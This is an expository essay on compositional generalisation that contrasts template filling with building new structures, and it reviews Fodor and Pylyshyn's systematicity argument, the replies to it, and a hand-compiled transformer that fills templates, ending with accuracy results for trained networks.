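# Compositional generalisation in neural networks and brains: filling templates and building new structures

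## What compositional generalisation is, and what a template is

Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of known parts by using knowledge of the parts and how they combine. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, give the example of a child who learns to skip and can then skip backwards, or skip around a cone twice, without further teaching. A learner without this ability would have to learn each combination separately.

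The idea goes back to a principle about meaning, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) states as follows. The meaning of a complex expression depends entirely on its structure, or how its parts fit together, and the meanings of those parts, called constituents. Structure matters because the same words in the same order can have different meanings. In "big dogs and cats", "big" can describe both the dogs and the cats, or only the dogs.

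Systematicity and productivity describe what compositional thinkers can do. Systematicity means that the ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think related ones, so anyone who can think "John saw Mary" can also think "Mary saw John". Productivity is the ability to form and understand indefinitely many thoughts or sentences from finite means. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn based a famous argument against neural network models of the mind on these two properties.

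### A toy language

Researchers like to study these abilities with nonsense words. If a language model is given an example in which "twice x" becomes "x x" and then correctly turns "twice a" into "a a", it may simply be using its knowledge of English. Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, therefore want the same result when "thrice" or "GBq3" replaces "twice".

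The following small language is an adaptation of the one that Lake and Baroni taught to people and networks (several of the words had other meanings there). It has three colour words and two function words:

- dax means RED, fep means BLUE, lug means GREEN.
- "x blicket" repeats the meaning of x three times, so "dax blicket" means RED RED RED.
- "x zup y" gives the meaning of y and then that of x, so "dax zup fep" means BLUE RED.

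The two rules are [x blicket] = [x][x][x] and [x zup y] = [y][x], where square brackets stand for "the meaning of" and x and y can each be a single word or a longer expression. Allowing longer expressions makes some phrases ambiguous. For example, "dax zup fep blicket" means BLUE BLUE BLUE RED if it is read as dax zup (fep blicket), but BLUE RED BLUE RED BLUE RED if it is read as (dax zup fep) blicket. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, point out the same ambiguity in Lake and Baroni's material, where a query of the form "A before B twice" can be bracketed in two ways. Lake and Baroni settle such cases by ranking the rules. In the toy language, blicket applies before zup unless brackets show otherwise, so dax zup (fep blicket) is the default reading.

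### Roles, fillers and templates

A role is a position in a structure, such as the subject of a sentence or the x in "x zup y". A filler is the item that occupies it. "Dax zup fep" and "fep zup dax" contain the same three words, but dax and fep swap roles, so the answer changes from BLUE RED to RED BLUE.

So a system has to keep track of which filler occupies which role, which is called binding. Kurth-Nelson, Behrens and colleagues (2022), in *Replay and compositional computation*, illustrate it with the words "attacked", "alligator" and "python". The words alone don't show who attacked whom, but binding the python to the role of attacker and the alligator to that of victim makes the meaning clear. *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience* (2016), following Gary Marcus and colleagues, defines variable binding as the "tying together of two bits of information", a variable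 and an arbitrary instance of it. Because the instance is arbitrary, the system must be able to undo a binding, so that the alligator can be the attacker in the next sentence and still be the same alligator.

A template is a fixed pattern with open slots, whose shape does not change when something fills the slots. Smolensky and colleagues give this one:

"x was V by y" becomes "V (y, x)"

It turns "the program was translated by a compiler" into "translated (a compiler, the program)", and "my big dog was chased by a small black cat" into "chased (a small black cat, my big dog)". The words "was" and "by" never change, and they mark where one filler ends and the next begins. The fillers can vary in length, but each moves as a whole block, with no need to analyse its internal structure.

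To fill a template, a system has to find the slot boundaries, bind each string to its slot and copy the strings out in a different order. Smolensky and colleagues list 13 properties of symbolic computation and find that even a template that only swaps two strings requires 11 of them. The other two are recursion and the combination of several templates.

Rule composition means applying one rule to the output of another. In (dax blicket) zup fep, the blicket rule first produces RED RED RED, and the zup rule then puts BLUE in front of it. A mechanism that only moved blocks would put the filler "dax blicket" after BLUE without interpreting it. Recursion is the special case in which a rule can apply to its own output, so that structures nest inside structures of the same kind. For example, (dax blicket) blicket applies the blicket rule twice and gives nine REDs.

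### Four kinds of novelty

"New combination" covers several quite different demands. The toy language separates them:

| What is new | What the learner has met | Test | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filler | dax blicket, fep blicket, and lug on its own | lug blicket | GREEN GREEN GREEN |
| The combination of rules | blicket and zup, but never together | (dax blicket) zup fep | BLUE RED RED RED |
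| The form of a rule | only rules whose outputs contain two to eight copies of their arguments | a word that repeats lug once, or nine times | GREEN, or nine GREENs |
| The length or depth | at most two function words in an expression | ((dax zup fep) blicket) zup lug | GREEN BLUE RED BLUE RED BLUE RED |

A fixed template can handle only the new filler, because the pattern "x blicket" already exists and "lug" fills the slot. Linguists who test semantic parsers (programs that turn sentences into logical formulas) call this lexical generalisation. Kim and Linzen's *COGS* (2020) introduced the contrast with structural generalisation, in which the structure of the sentence is new. *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models* (2022) describes lexical generalisation as "smart template filling". Kurth-Nelson and colleagues make much the same distinction for the brain, between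 fitting new entities into a "static template" and producing compounds in which the roles are arranged in a new way.

A template could cover the combined rules if the learner already had the right one. Someone who had seen "fep blicket zup lug" might have stored the larger pattern "x blicket zup y" with the answer y x x x, and could then handle "dax blicket zup fep" by filling in the two variables. For that learner, the same expression would no longer test rule composition. Whether an item requires composition therefore depends as much on what the learner has already seen as on the item itself, so interpreting a score requires knowing the training set.

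A learner that has practised on many small languages may meet a rule of an unfamiliar form in the next one. *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues, 2026) examines a family of languages in which the output side of every function rule mentions its arguments between two and eight times in total. A word that gives its argument back once falls outside that range, however simple it looks to a person, and so does a word that repeats its argument nine times. The learner still sees examples of the new word, such as "dax wif" giving RED and "fep wif" giving BLUE, but it has no pattern of that form to fill in and must first build one. The ninefold word would turn "dax" into nine REDs, which is also what "dax blicket blicket" means when a familiar rule is used twice. The answer alone may therefore not reveal whether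 the learner has used a new form of rule.

Longer expressions tend to be more deeply nested, but length and depth are different properties. "Dax zup fep" and "dax blicket blicket" both have three words, but only the second nests one rule inside another. *ReCOGS* (2023) notes that deeper nesting in the COGS benchmark always produces longer sequences, so a failure there could come from either depth or length. After an opening colour word, each step adds either "blicket" or "zup" followed by one of three colour words. These four options give the language 3 × 4ⁿ unbracketed expressions with n function words, which is 12 for one function word and more than three million for ten. A finite set of templates, each with a finite number of slots, will miss nearly all of the language's expressions because they can be longer and more deeply nested than any of the templates.

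Other authors classify generalisation differently. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) uses a single test, which it calls systematicity, for recombining known parts and known rules, and treats generalisation to longer sequences separately, as productivity. In 1994 the philosopher Robert Hadley proposed a scale based on the positions a word has occupied, which Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) have taken up again in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*. Weak systematicity covers new sentences in which every word appears in a position it has occupied before; quasi-systematicity extends this to embedded clauses; strong systematicity also covers words in positions that are new to them. By that measure, "lug blicket" requires more than weak systematicity if "lug" has only appeared alone. A template is still enough to solve it, so a higher place on Hadley's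 scale does not necessarily mean that a task requires new structure.

### Recurrent networks, transformers and in-context learning

An artificial neural network consists of units that each compute a weighted sum of their inputs and pass the result through a non-linear function. Training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the error on a set of examples. The training distribution is the range of cases in that set and how often they occur. A case outside it is out of distribution.

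A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time. At each step it computes a new hidden state, which is a single list of numbers, from the old one and the incoming item. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) explains that the network must fit everything that could matter later into that one list. At the end of "dax zup fep", the hidden state has to hold both colours, their order and the zup. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), a common variety, adds learned gates that control what the state keeps and drops.

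A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, keeps a separate vector for every position, and any position can draw information directly from others. The mechanism is attention. From the vector at each position the network computes three more, a query, a key and a value, by multiplying it with three learned matrices. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key measures how well they match. A function called softmax turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and the position receives the average of the values under those weights. For all positions at once,

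Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V,

where Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. Each set of three matrices is an attention head; a layer has several heads, and a transformer has several layers. The formula itself takes no account of word order, so Lake and Baroni's transformer, like most, adds a code for position to each input vector. Without one, its encoder would have no basis for separating "dax zup fep" from "fep zup dax". Neither a standard transformer nor a standard recurrent network comes with roles, fillers or rules installed. If something in the trained network does the work of a role, training put it there.

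In-context learning means inferring a task from examples in the input, without changing the network's weights. Ordinary learning, called in-weight learning, stores what it acquires in the weights. Smolensky and colleagues give a model one question with its answer, then a second question, which it must answer by continuing the pattern. Lake and Baroni's network receives its study examples and the new instruction as one long input. In this setting, an item can be new relative to the examples in the input without being a new kind of task. "Lug blicket" may be absent from those examples even though the network is thoroughly familiar from training with applying a tripling word to a new colour. Lake and Baroni therefore distinguish test items outside the study examples from whole tasks outside the training distribution.

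### What a system does and how it represents what it does

Correct answers don't show how a system produced them. Russin and colleagues retell the philosopher Gareth Evans's example of a language with ten names and ten predicates, which combine into 100 sentences. One speaker might know the twenty meanings and a rule for joining them, while another might have memorised the meaning of each sentence separately. Both would say and understand the same things. Similarly, the toy language has 15 expressions with at most one function word, so a 15-line table can reproduce them all.

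Evans's remedy was to teach the speaker a new name in one sentence and see whether the speaker could combine it with the other nine predicates. The list of 100 facts would not help with this. Most experiments on compositional generalisation use the same logic. It is good logic, but a learner can still pass by using a clever enough shortcut. Vegner and colleagues recall a task in which animals see a pair of items, such as two red shapes, and must choose another pair that stands in the same relation, such as two blue ones. Success seemed to show that the animals grasped "same" and "different", until Mike Young and colleagues showed that some animals were responding to how varied the items on display were.

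Vegner and colleagues therefore distinguish behavioural systematicity, a pattern in what a system does, from representational systematicity, a property of its internal states. They note that Fodor and Pylyshyn's claims were about representational systematicity. Duneau (2025), in *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models*, draws a related distinction for machine learning. Some models consist of components that combine according to a grammar, so a researcher can take the model apart and study each one. Others compute a function that behaves as if they were built this way, but have no visible components of this kind.

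Willkomm and colleagues use the distinction to rank kinds of evidence. They give the least weight to accuracy on a standard test set and more to behaviour under controlled changes of structure. The strongest evidence would be recovering an explicit grammar from the network's internal computations and showing that this grammar accounts for its answers. In their view, behaviour can reveal a failure to apply rules systematically but can never prove that the network has the rules. Vegner and colleagues caution that a system may fail even when one component has well-structured representations, because another component loses their benefit before the system produces an answer, much as a distracted child can fail a test of something the child knows.

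## The argument from systematicity and productivity

When Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* appeared in 1988, many psychologists and philosophers hoped that neural networks would replace the "classical" picture of the mind as a system that manipulates symbols. Their movement was called connectionism.

Both camps agreed that minds have internal states that represent things, but they disagreed about how these states relate to one another. In a classical theory, one representation can contain others as parts, and mental processes respond to how the parts fit together. In the networks that Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind, representations are related only causally, with activity in one raising or lowering activity in another.

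Their argument has five steps:

1. Human thought is productive, systematic, compositional and coherent in its inferences.
2. This is no accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. If representations have constituents and mental processes respond to them, all four features follow.
4. If representations have no constituents, any collection of abilities could make up a mind, and the four features would be a coincidence.
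5. So mental representations have constituents. A network may be what a symbol system runs on, but it is not by itself a theory of thinking.

### Why the parts have to be real

Fodor and Pylyshyn compare two simple machines that infer A from "A and B". One is a network in which a node labelled "A&B" excites a node labelled "A". The other writes P whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears on its tape.

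In the network, the label "A&B" contains the label "A", but the node labelled "A&B" doesn't contain the node labelled "A". The network would run the same way if someone swapped the labels. On the machine's tape, the expression "A&B" does contain an "A", and the machine's rule picks it out by its position. The same rule therefore works for any conjunction, however complicated its two sides are, such as "(A or B or C) and (D or E or F)". The network would need new nodes and a new connection to handle that expression.

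Fodor and Pylyshyn mean this literally. They hold that the parts of a symbol correspond to physical parts of a brain state, and that the physical arrangement causes the behaviour. If F gives the physical state that encodes an expression, then

F[P&Q] = B(F[P], F[Q]),

where B is whatever physical relation stands for "&". Encoding (A&B)&C takes two applications of this rule, with the same B each time. A process that responds to B can therefore work at every level of the expression.

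A network that represents thoughts as sets of features, rather than building them from parts, can mix up two thoughts held at once. It might represent "John loves Mary" as {John-agent, loves, Mary-patient}. But then "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" has the same six features as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". Finer features, such as being the one who loves Mary, would separate the two, but a mind would need roughly as many features as there are sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that English has about as many well-formed twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe.

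### Four features of thought

The argument from productivity is the oldest. The obvious way for a finite brain to have indefinitely many thoughts is to build them from a finite set of parts, using rules that can apply repeatedly. Connectionists denied that human capacities are unbounded, so Fodor and Pylyshyn set this argument aside and looked for one with a weaker premise.

Fodor and Pylyshyn appeal to systematicity: the ability to produce some sentences comes with the ability to produce related ones. A tourist with a phrase book can learn to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers never have such gaps. Anyone who knows that "John" and "the girl" are noun phrases, that "loves" is a transitive verb, and that a noun phrase, a transitive verb and another noun phrase make a sentence can form both "John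 loves the girl" and "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn use the word "punctate" for a mind without such connections, such as one made up of seventy-four unrelated thoughts.

The step from sentences to thoughts assumes that to understand a sentence is to have the thought it expresses. Salje (2019), in *Talking Our Way to Systematicity*, points out that the inference from systematic language to systematic thought needs separate support. Fodor and Pylyshyn also argue from animals. They think it would be very odd to find an animal that could learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle, but could never learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger. They admit that this is an empirical question, and say they are prepared to bet on the answer rather than giving evidence for it.

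Compositionality adds a claim about meaning. "Loves" must contribute about the same thing to "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John", or understanding one would be no help with the other. Idioms lack this property, so knowing what "kick" and "bucket" mean doesn't help with "kick the bucket".

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky suggested that meanings in a network vary with context, so that "coffee" in a can, on a tree and in a man would have different representations with only a family resemblance. Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that some inferences are valid only if a term keeps the same meaning throughout. For example, turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. If "slower than" picks out merely similar relations in these sentences, someone has to say what kind of similarity guarantees the conclusion. It isn't enough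 for the relations to be transitive, since "furrier than" is transitive too.

The last feature is that people who can draw one inference can generally draw others of the same logical form. Someone who infers P from "P and Q and R" will also infer P from "P and Q". In a network with a separate node for each premise, either ability could exist without the other. Such a network could equally model a mind that draws the inference from premises with one, three or five parts but not two, four or six, or only from premises that it acquired on a particular day of the week.

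### A lookup table that gets everything right

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, use a very small language to distinguish systematic behaviour from an explanation of it. The language has two names, a and b, and one relation, R, so it has only four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A four-row table pairing each sentence with its meaning always gives the right meaning, and is probably also the most efficient design for a language this small.

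Suppose that everyone who speaks the language understands all four sentences. The table does not explain this, because it would still be a valid table without the row for bRa. Each row can be present or absent, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible tables. Eight of them contain aRb, and four of those eight lack bRa. If minds were tables, people who understood "Ann sees Bob" but not "Bob sees Ann" should be common.

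The rule "any name, then R, then any name" excludes such people, because a speaker who can form aRb must know both names, and anyone who knows both names can form all four sentences. As in Evans's test, the table and the rule also differ when a speaker learns a new name. A third name, c, adds five sentences, so the table needs five new rows, while the rule needs only the new name.

Fodor and Pylyshyn did not deny that a network could behave systematically. They considered a connectionist who simply stipulates that every network with a node for aRb also has one for bRa. They replied that the stipulation needs a mechanism that explains why nature produces only networks of this kind.

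### Why templates fall short

The famous examples about John and Mary are evidence against a list of separate sentences, but a single template with two slots, "any name, then R, then any name", fully explains them as long as both slots accept the same fillers. Templates run into difficulty when sentences have different structures.

Take a language with 100 nouns and 50 verbs. The template "noun verb noun" gives 100 × 50 × 100 = 500,000 sentences, all of one shape. Putting "noun thinks that" in front multiplies the number by 100 each time:

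| Embeddings | Shape | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | noun verb noun | 500,000 |
| 1 | noun thinks that noun verb noun | 50 million |
| 2 | noun thinks that noun thinks that noun verb noun | 5 billion |

A learner who had only the template in the top row could get hundreds of thousands of new sentences right and still fail on every sentence in the other two rows. A learner can therefore score well on a large test without being able to build new structures.

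A learner who relies on templates needs a new one for every row. Two rules cover the whole table and every row that could come after it:

- A sentence can be "noun verb noun".
- A sentence can be "noun thinks that" followed by a sentence.

One extra template per row may look like a small price. It stops being small once the language has a second way of combining sentences, such as joining two of them with "and". Let T(d) be the number of shapes with at most d layers of combination, counting different bracketings separately. Then T(0) = 1, and

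T(d) = 1 + T(d−1) + T(d−1)²,

because a sentence is either simple, or a "thinks that" sentence built on a smaller one, or a pair of smaller ones. The values are 1, 3, 13, 183 and 33,673, and with five layers there are more than a billion shapes. The recursive grammar has grown from two rules to three.

A store of templates is also a list, so it has the same weakness as the table with four rows. A learner could have the templates for one and three embeddings without having the template for two. Such a learner could understand "Ann thinks that Bob saw Carl" but not "Dan thinks that Ann thinks that Bob saw Carl", and yet understand a sentence with a third "thinks that". Nobody seems to be like this. The argument from systematicity therefore applies to sentence structures as well as to words, and it does not assume that anyone can understand infinitely many sentences.

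### Do finite creatures need unbounded capacity?

The connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland thought that unlimited nesting was a poor description of how people process language. Their example was "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", which is grammatical and has only two embedded clauses. Hardly anyone can follow it, so a mechanism that handled such sentences without effort would be a bad model of human language processing.

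The classical reply distinguishes competence, what a person knows about the language, from performance, what the person manages to do with limited memory, time and attention. Someone who can't multiply two six-digit numbers in their head may manage it on paper without learning any more arithmetic. Fodor and Pylyshyn say that people often do better with language too when they have more time, more motivation or a pencil. They also argue that classical machines allow for this naturally. Lengthening the tape of a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) adds memory without changing the program, whereas adding units to a network changes its connections and hence what it computes.

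The distinction between competence and performance is open to abuse. Andreas (2020), in the lecture slides *Fodor & Pylyshyn 1998 Lake & Baroni 2018*, contrasts Chomsky's ideal speaker, who has no memory limits and makes no slips, with a complaint by the linguist William Labov. Labov wrote in 1971 that the distinction's main purpose had been "to help the linguist exclude data which he finds inconvenient to handle". If every failure counts as a lapse of performance, no failure can disprove the claim about competence.

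The claim that a learner's errors come from limited memory or time can be tested. If the learner has the rule and lacks only these resources, more time or a sheet of paper should remove the errors without further teaching. If errors persist when memory and time are plentiful, the learner probably lacks the rule. This test is equally fair to networks and people, and anyone who blames memory for the errors of either should be willing to accept it.

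Fodor and Pylyshyn have the stronger argument about the sentence with the man, the boy and the girl. Nesting alone can't explain why it is hard, because "this is the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat" nests just as deeply and is easy. McClelland and Alan Kawamoto suggested that a listener could handle easy cases like this by attaching each phrase to its neighbours, without recovering the whole structure. But easy sentences can also connect words that are far apart, as in "What did the girl promise your friends that she would read?", where "what" is the object of "read".

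The productivity argument depends less on infinity than the dispute suggests. Miller's estimate covered only twenty-word sentences, and there are already too many of those for anyone to store one by one. Fodor and Pylyshyn also note that unbounded capacity can be a by-product of the simplest theory. The two rules for "thinks that" sentences set no upper limit on embedding, and a grammar that stopped at three embeddings would need an extra rule.

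None of this proves that people have the recursive rule. Someone who never went beyond three embeddings could handle that small language with four templates. We could distinguish the rule from the templates by testing whether people can handle a fourth embedding without further learning once memory is no longer the obstacle.

The point about adding memory also applies less well to modern networks. It fits networks with a fixed number of units, which most connectionists used in 1988. In a transformer, a longer input produces more vectors, which add working memory without changing the weights. However, the number of layers stays fixed, which still limits how many steps the transformer can take in one pass. Andreas's slides similarly compare giving a classical machine more memory to giving a modern network more steps, layers or numerical precision.

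### The dilemma, and two ways out

*Systematicity redux* (2009) presents the challenge to connectionism as a dilemma. If connectionism can't explain why thought is systematic, it fails as a theory of how the mind is organised. If it explains systematicity by implementing a language of thought, a system of mental symbols with parts and grammar, it offers no alternative to the language-of-thought theory.

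Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a neural network could implement a symbolic system. A computer is also a network of simple elements that pass activity to one another, and nobody concludes that its programs work by spreading activity. But they thought that connectionism, as a theory of implementation, would constrain psychology no more than biochemistry does.

Smolensky accepted the challenge but rejected the conclusion. According to Goodale and Mascarenhas, he agreed that systematicity follows almost automatically in a symbol system and takes considerable ingenuity to achieve in a network. He then proposed achieving it by binding roles to fillers with an operation called the tensor product, which gives a network something like constituents. In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, Chater and Oaksford (1990) object to the premise that the presence or absence of structure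 divides the two camps, because connectionists had made numerous attempts to build structured representations into networks.

Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, argues that Fodor and Pylyshyn's case against networks rules out too much. They first show that a network with one node per concept can't have compositional representations, then say that nothing changes if each concept is a pattern over many nodes. These two cases cover every possible network, including one that implements a symbol system. But everyone, including Fodor and Pylyshyn, agrees that such a network can have compositional representations. Chalmers objects that simply exempting these networks doesn't fix the argument. A corrected argument that allows for them may allow for other networks too.

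Chalmers locates the error in extending the argument from single nodes to patterns. If each concept always occupies the same place in the network, the network can combine concepts only by activating them together, so it represents "the girl loves John" and "John loves the girl" identically. Patterns don't have to stay in one place, so a network can represent John one way as the lover and another way as the loved. Chalmers finds this in several models of the time, including Smolensky's.

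This is a good objection to the claim that networks can't represent structure unless they copy a classical machine, but it is a weaker response to the demand for an explanation of systematicity. Chalmers himself says that movable representations allow compositional meaning without guaranteeing it, and Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted a guarantee. A network that implements a symbol system is systematic because of the symbol system, and other networks with movable patterns may or may not be systematic.

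A training method that reliably produced systematic networks would come closer to a guarantee. Woydt and colleagues argue that such a method would contradict Fodor and Pylyshyn, whereas a single network with compositional abilities wouldn't. Lake and Baroni say their meta-learning method meets the challenge, but Woydt and colleagues dispute this, as do Goodale and Mascarenhas.

### How new is a new sentence?

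Other connectionists responded with experiments in which networks handled sentences absent from their training. Hadley (1992) introduced the grades of weak, quasi- and strong systematicity in *Compositionality and Systematicity in Connectionist Language Learning* to assess such results.

One of his cases is a network by Mark St. John and McClelland that learned to assign roles such as agent, action and patient to the parts of simple sentences. With ten nouns, ten verbs and both active and passive forms, the language had 10 × 10 × 10 × 2 = 2,000 sentences. The network trained on 1,750 of them and got 97% of the other 250 right.

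This result is weaker than it sounds, because the network had almost certainly been trained on every word in every position. Each noun fills any given position in 200 of the 2,000 sentences. For a noun never to appear in that position during training, all 200 would have had to fall among the 250 test sentences, which is next to impossible with a random split. Only the combinations were new, so the result demonstrates weak systematicity. Hadley adds that the training targets were already sequences of role and filler pairs, so the experimenters had supplied the structure that Fodor and Pylyshyn say a mind needs.

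Hadley thinks people do better. In his hypothetical example, a child at the zoo hears "look at the otter", asks what an otter is, and may soon say that this otter is chasing the other one, even though she has never heard the word as a subject. He also cites a 1974 study by Nancy Katz and colleagues in which young children understood newly taught nouns in sentences within minutes.

The grades are a fair way to compare a learner's test with its training, and they make many high scores look less impressive. They are much less informative about structure, since one flexible template can be enough for the top grade. Even quasi-systematicity requires both the embedded sentence and the sentence containing it to have the same structure as sentences in training.

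### Are symbol systems systematic by necessity?

Some critics, including the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa, objected that a symbol system doesn't have to be systematic either, so a classical theory also needs extra assumptions to explain systematicity. In Andreas's example, a grammar has one class of noun phrase for subjects and another for objects, with "the cat" in the first and "the mat" in the second. It will produce "the cat sat on the mat" but never "the mat sat on the cat", even though it is an ordinary set of symbolic rules.

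In the language with four sentences, each slot could have its own list of permitted names. A grammar that produces aRb must allow a in the first slot and b in the second, but it may or may not allow the other name in each. That makes four possible grammars, only one of which also produces bRa. Having constituents therefore doesn't guarantee systematicity, which comes from the assumption that both slots draw on a single list.

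Goodale and Mascarenhas reply that the single list is the default, because a grammar with gaps needs additional distinctions that have to be justified and a systematic grammar does not. This reply has some force, but it shows that systematic grammars are simpler rather than that grammars must be systematic. It also requires a reason to think that evolution or learning prefers grammars that are simple by a logician's standards. Goodale and Mascarenhas report that dissatisfaction with this kind of answer led Steven Phillips and William Wilson to category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies structures through the mappings between them. Phillips and Wilson wanted to pick out exactly those symbolic theories that have to be systematic.

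So neither classicism nor connectionism explains systematicity from its basic commitments alone. Classicists still have an advantage, because the extra assumption they need is easy to state. Connectionists have to explain systematicity through a network's architecture, its training or both, and in 1988 nobody had such an explanation.

### Are people as systematic as the argument assumes?

The argument also depends on its description of people, which Fodor and Pylyshyn support with examples but very little data. The philosopher Kent Johnson argued in 2004 that language is not systematic in the sense they need.

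English has gaps in its systematicity. Andreas points out that "the cat sat on itself" is grammatical and "itself sat on the cat" is not. A defender can reply that "itself" belongs to a different category from "the cat", so the claim never covered it. That is reasonable as grammar, but if words belong to the same category only when they can replace each other, then systematicity amounts to the claim that interchangeable words are interchangeable. It has content only if there is some other way to tell which words belong together. Fodor and Pylyshyn concede that it is uncertain how systematic natural languages are.

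Randall O'Reilly and colleagues drew on neuroscience to question how systematic people are. They see the brain's basic processing as sensitive to context, with limited systematicity emerging on top of it. If they are right, a perfectly systematic model would be a poor model of a person.

In *Systematicity*, Phillips and Halford present data from human subjects that they take as strong support for generalisation based purely on structure. In their simulations, two common types of network, feedforward and recurrent, generalised less well than the people did, but networks based on tensor products overcame this limitation. On this approach, systematicity is a matter of degree that experimenters can measure in both people and models.

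If people are systematic only to a degree, an occasional gap in a network's performance doesn't show that it works differently from a mind. A fair comparison has to establish which gaps people have, how large they are and whether the network has the same ones. The original argument still holds in a weaker form. Even imperfectly systematic speakers don't just rely on memorised phrases, and a theory that treats their abilities as a list of sentences or templates doesn't explain why people who have one ability usually have related ones.

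## How a transformer fills a template

Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for a mechanism that makes related abilities occur together. Smolensky and colleagues describe such a mechanism for the simplest case, putting new fillers into one template. They wrote the procedure as a list of symbolic rules and compiled the rules into a transformer without training, so they know what every connection in the network does. This shows that a transformer can fill templates by rule, but not that trained language models do so. Other researchers have searched trained models for comparable mechanisms.

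### The task

In the templatic generation task, the network has to infer a template from one solved example and apply it to a new question. The main case is called Swap:

- Example: B C V D E ⇒ D E V B C
- New question: F G V J K L ⇒ ?

The answer is J K L V F G, because the template is "x V y ⇒ y V x". Markers in the prompt show where each question and each answer begins, but nothing shows that V is a fixed part of the template or that B and C belong together. The letters have no meaning, and most test prompts use random pairs of letters, such as "oy" and "xf", with punctuation marks in place of V.

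A single example is enough because of two restrictions: no symbol occurs twice in the same question or answer, and the fillers in the new question share no symbols with those in the example.

### Finding the slots

The network works out the structure of the prompt as follows:

1. It uses the markers to split the prompt into an example question, an example answer, a new question and an answer still to be written.
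2. It finds the delimiters, which are the fixed parts of the template. V occurs in both questions, and fillers have to change from one question to the next, so V must be fixed.
3. It assigns the other strings in the example to slots. B C comes before V and D E comes after it, so they fill slots 1 and 2. The same symbols get the same labels in the example answer.
4. It carries the slots over to the new question. Whatever comes before V fills slot 1 and whatever comes after V fills slot 2, even though J K L is longer than D E.

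Every symbol now has a label:

| Part of the prompt | Symbols | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Example question | B C V D E | 1 1 V 2 2 |
| Example answer | D E V B C | 2 2 V 1 1 |
| New question | F G V J K L | 1 1 V 2 2 2 |

The example answer has the order slot 2, V, slot 1, and the new answer has to copy that order.

A transformer stores the labels in the vector it keeps for each position. Smolensky and colleagues divide each vector into sections, one for each variable: which symbol is here, which part of the prompt it belongs to, which slot it fills, and whether it comes first in that slot. Each rule has a condition and an action. For instance, if a symbol in the example answer matches a symbol in the example question, one rule copies the slot label from the question to the answer.

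Attention is well suited to this. The query at D's position in the answer contains D's symbol, and it matches the key at D's position in the question. This match is the rule's condition. The rule's action is to write the matched position's value, which contains the label "slot 2", into the vector at the answer position. Each rule takes up one layer, and the network has 29 layers. Ordinary attention averages over positions, but here each position takes its value from a single perfect match.

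One of the rules could not run in an ordinary language model. The V in the example question can be identified as a delimiter only when V occurs again in the new question, so the earlier position needs information from the later one. In a language model, positions cannot attend to later ones. A trained model would have to do this step differently, perhaps by identifying the delimiter only when it reaches the second V.

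### Writing the answer

The network writes its answer one symbol at a time, using one operation to continue the current slot and another to choose the next.

Continuing a slot is the easier of the two. After writing J, the network finds J in the new question and copies the symbol that follows it, K. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues found attention heads that do this in trained transformers and called them induction heads. The mechanism requires two heads in different layers. One head stores a copy of the preceding symbol at every position, so the position of K also records that J came before it. The other head compares the current symbol with these copies and retrieves the symbol at the matching position.

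This method fails at the end of a slot. In the prompt, L is followed by the marker that opens the answer, but the correct next symbol is V. Copying also fails after V, which is followed once each by D, B and J in the prompt, but should be followed by F in the answer.

To get from V to F, the network needs two lookups. It goes to the example answer and finds that slot 1 comes after V. Then it goes to the new question and retrieves the first symbol with the label "slot 1". The whole answer comes about like this:

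| Last symbol written | Operation | Basis for the choice | Next symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | next slot | the example answer begins with slot 2 | J |
| J | continue | K follows J in the new question | K |
| K | continue | L follows K in the new question | L |
| L | next slot | V follows slot 2 in the example answer | V |
| V | next slot | slot 1 follows V in the example answer | F |
| F | continue | G follows F in the new question | G |

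Choosing the next slot is more abstract because it depends on matching roles. L never occurs in the example, so comparing symbols could not connect it to anything there. L and E are alike only in that both come at the end of slot 2.

Another rule covers answers with fixed words that the question lacks. When the network turns "x V y" into "y was V by x", the new question doesn't contain "was", so the network copies it from the example answer.

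### What trained networks learn

Smolensky and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch on about 280,000 prompts. The training templates had one, two or four slots, and the fillers had one, two or four symbols. Each test changed one thing. One used fillers made of uppercase pairs, where the training templates had used lowercase. Another used fillers of seven symbols, and a third used templates with seven slots.

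| Network | Familiar cases | Unfamiliar symbols | Seven-symbol fillers | Seven slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer that reads and writes one sequence | 99.97% | 0.7% | 69% | 22% |
| The same, with attention layers only | 99.9% | 0.7% | 71% | 33% |
| Transformer with separate encoder and decoder | 86% | 0.5% | 63% | 18% |
| LSTM with attention | 64% | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Hand-compiled network | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

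The last row reports a check that the program works, using 1,000 prompts from each test. It is not evidence of what training can achieve.

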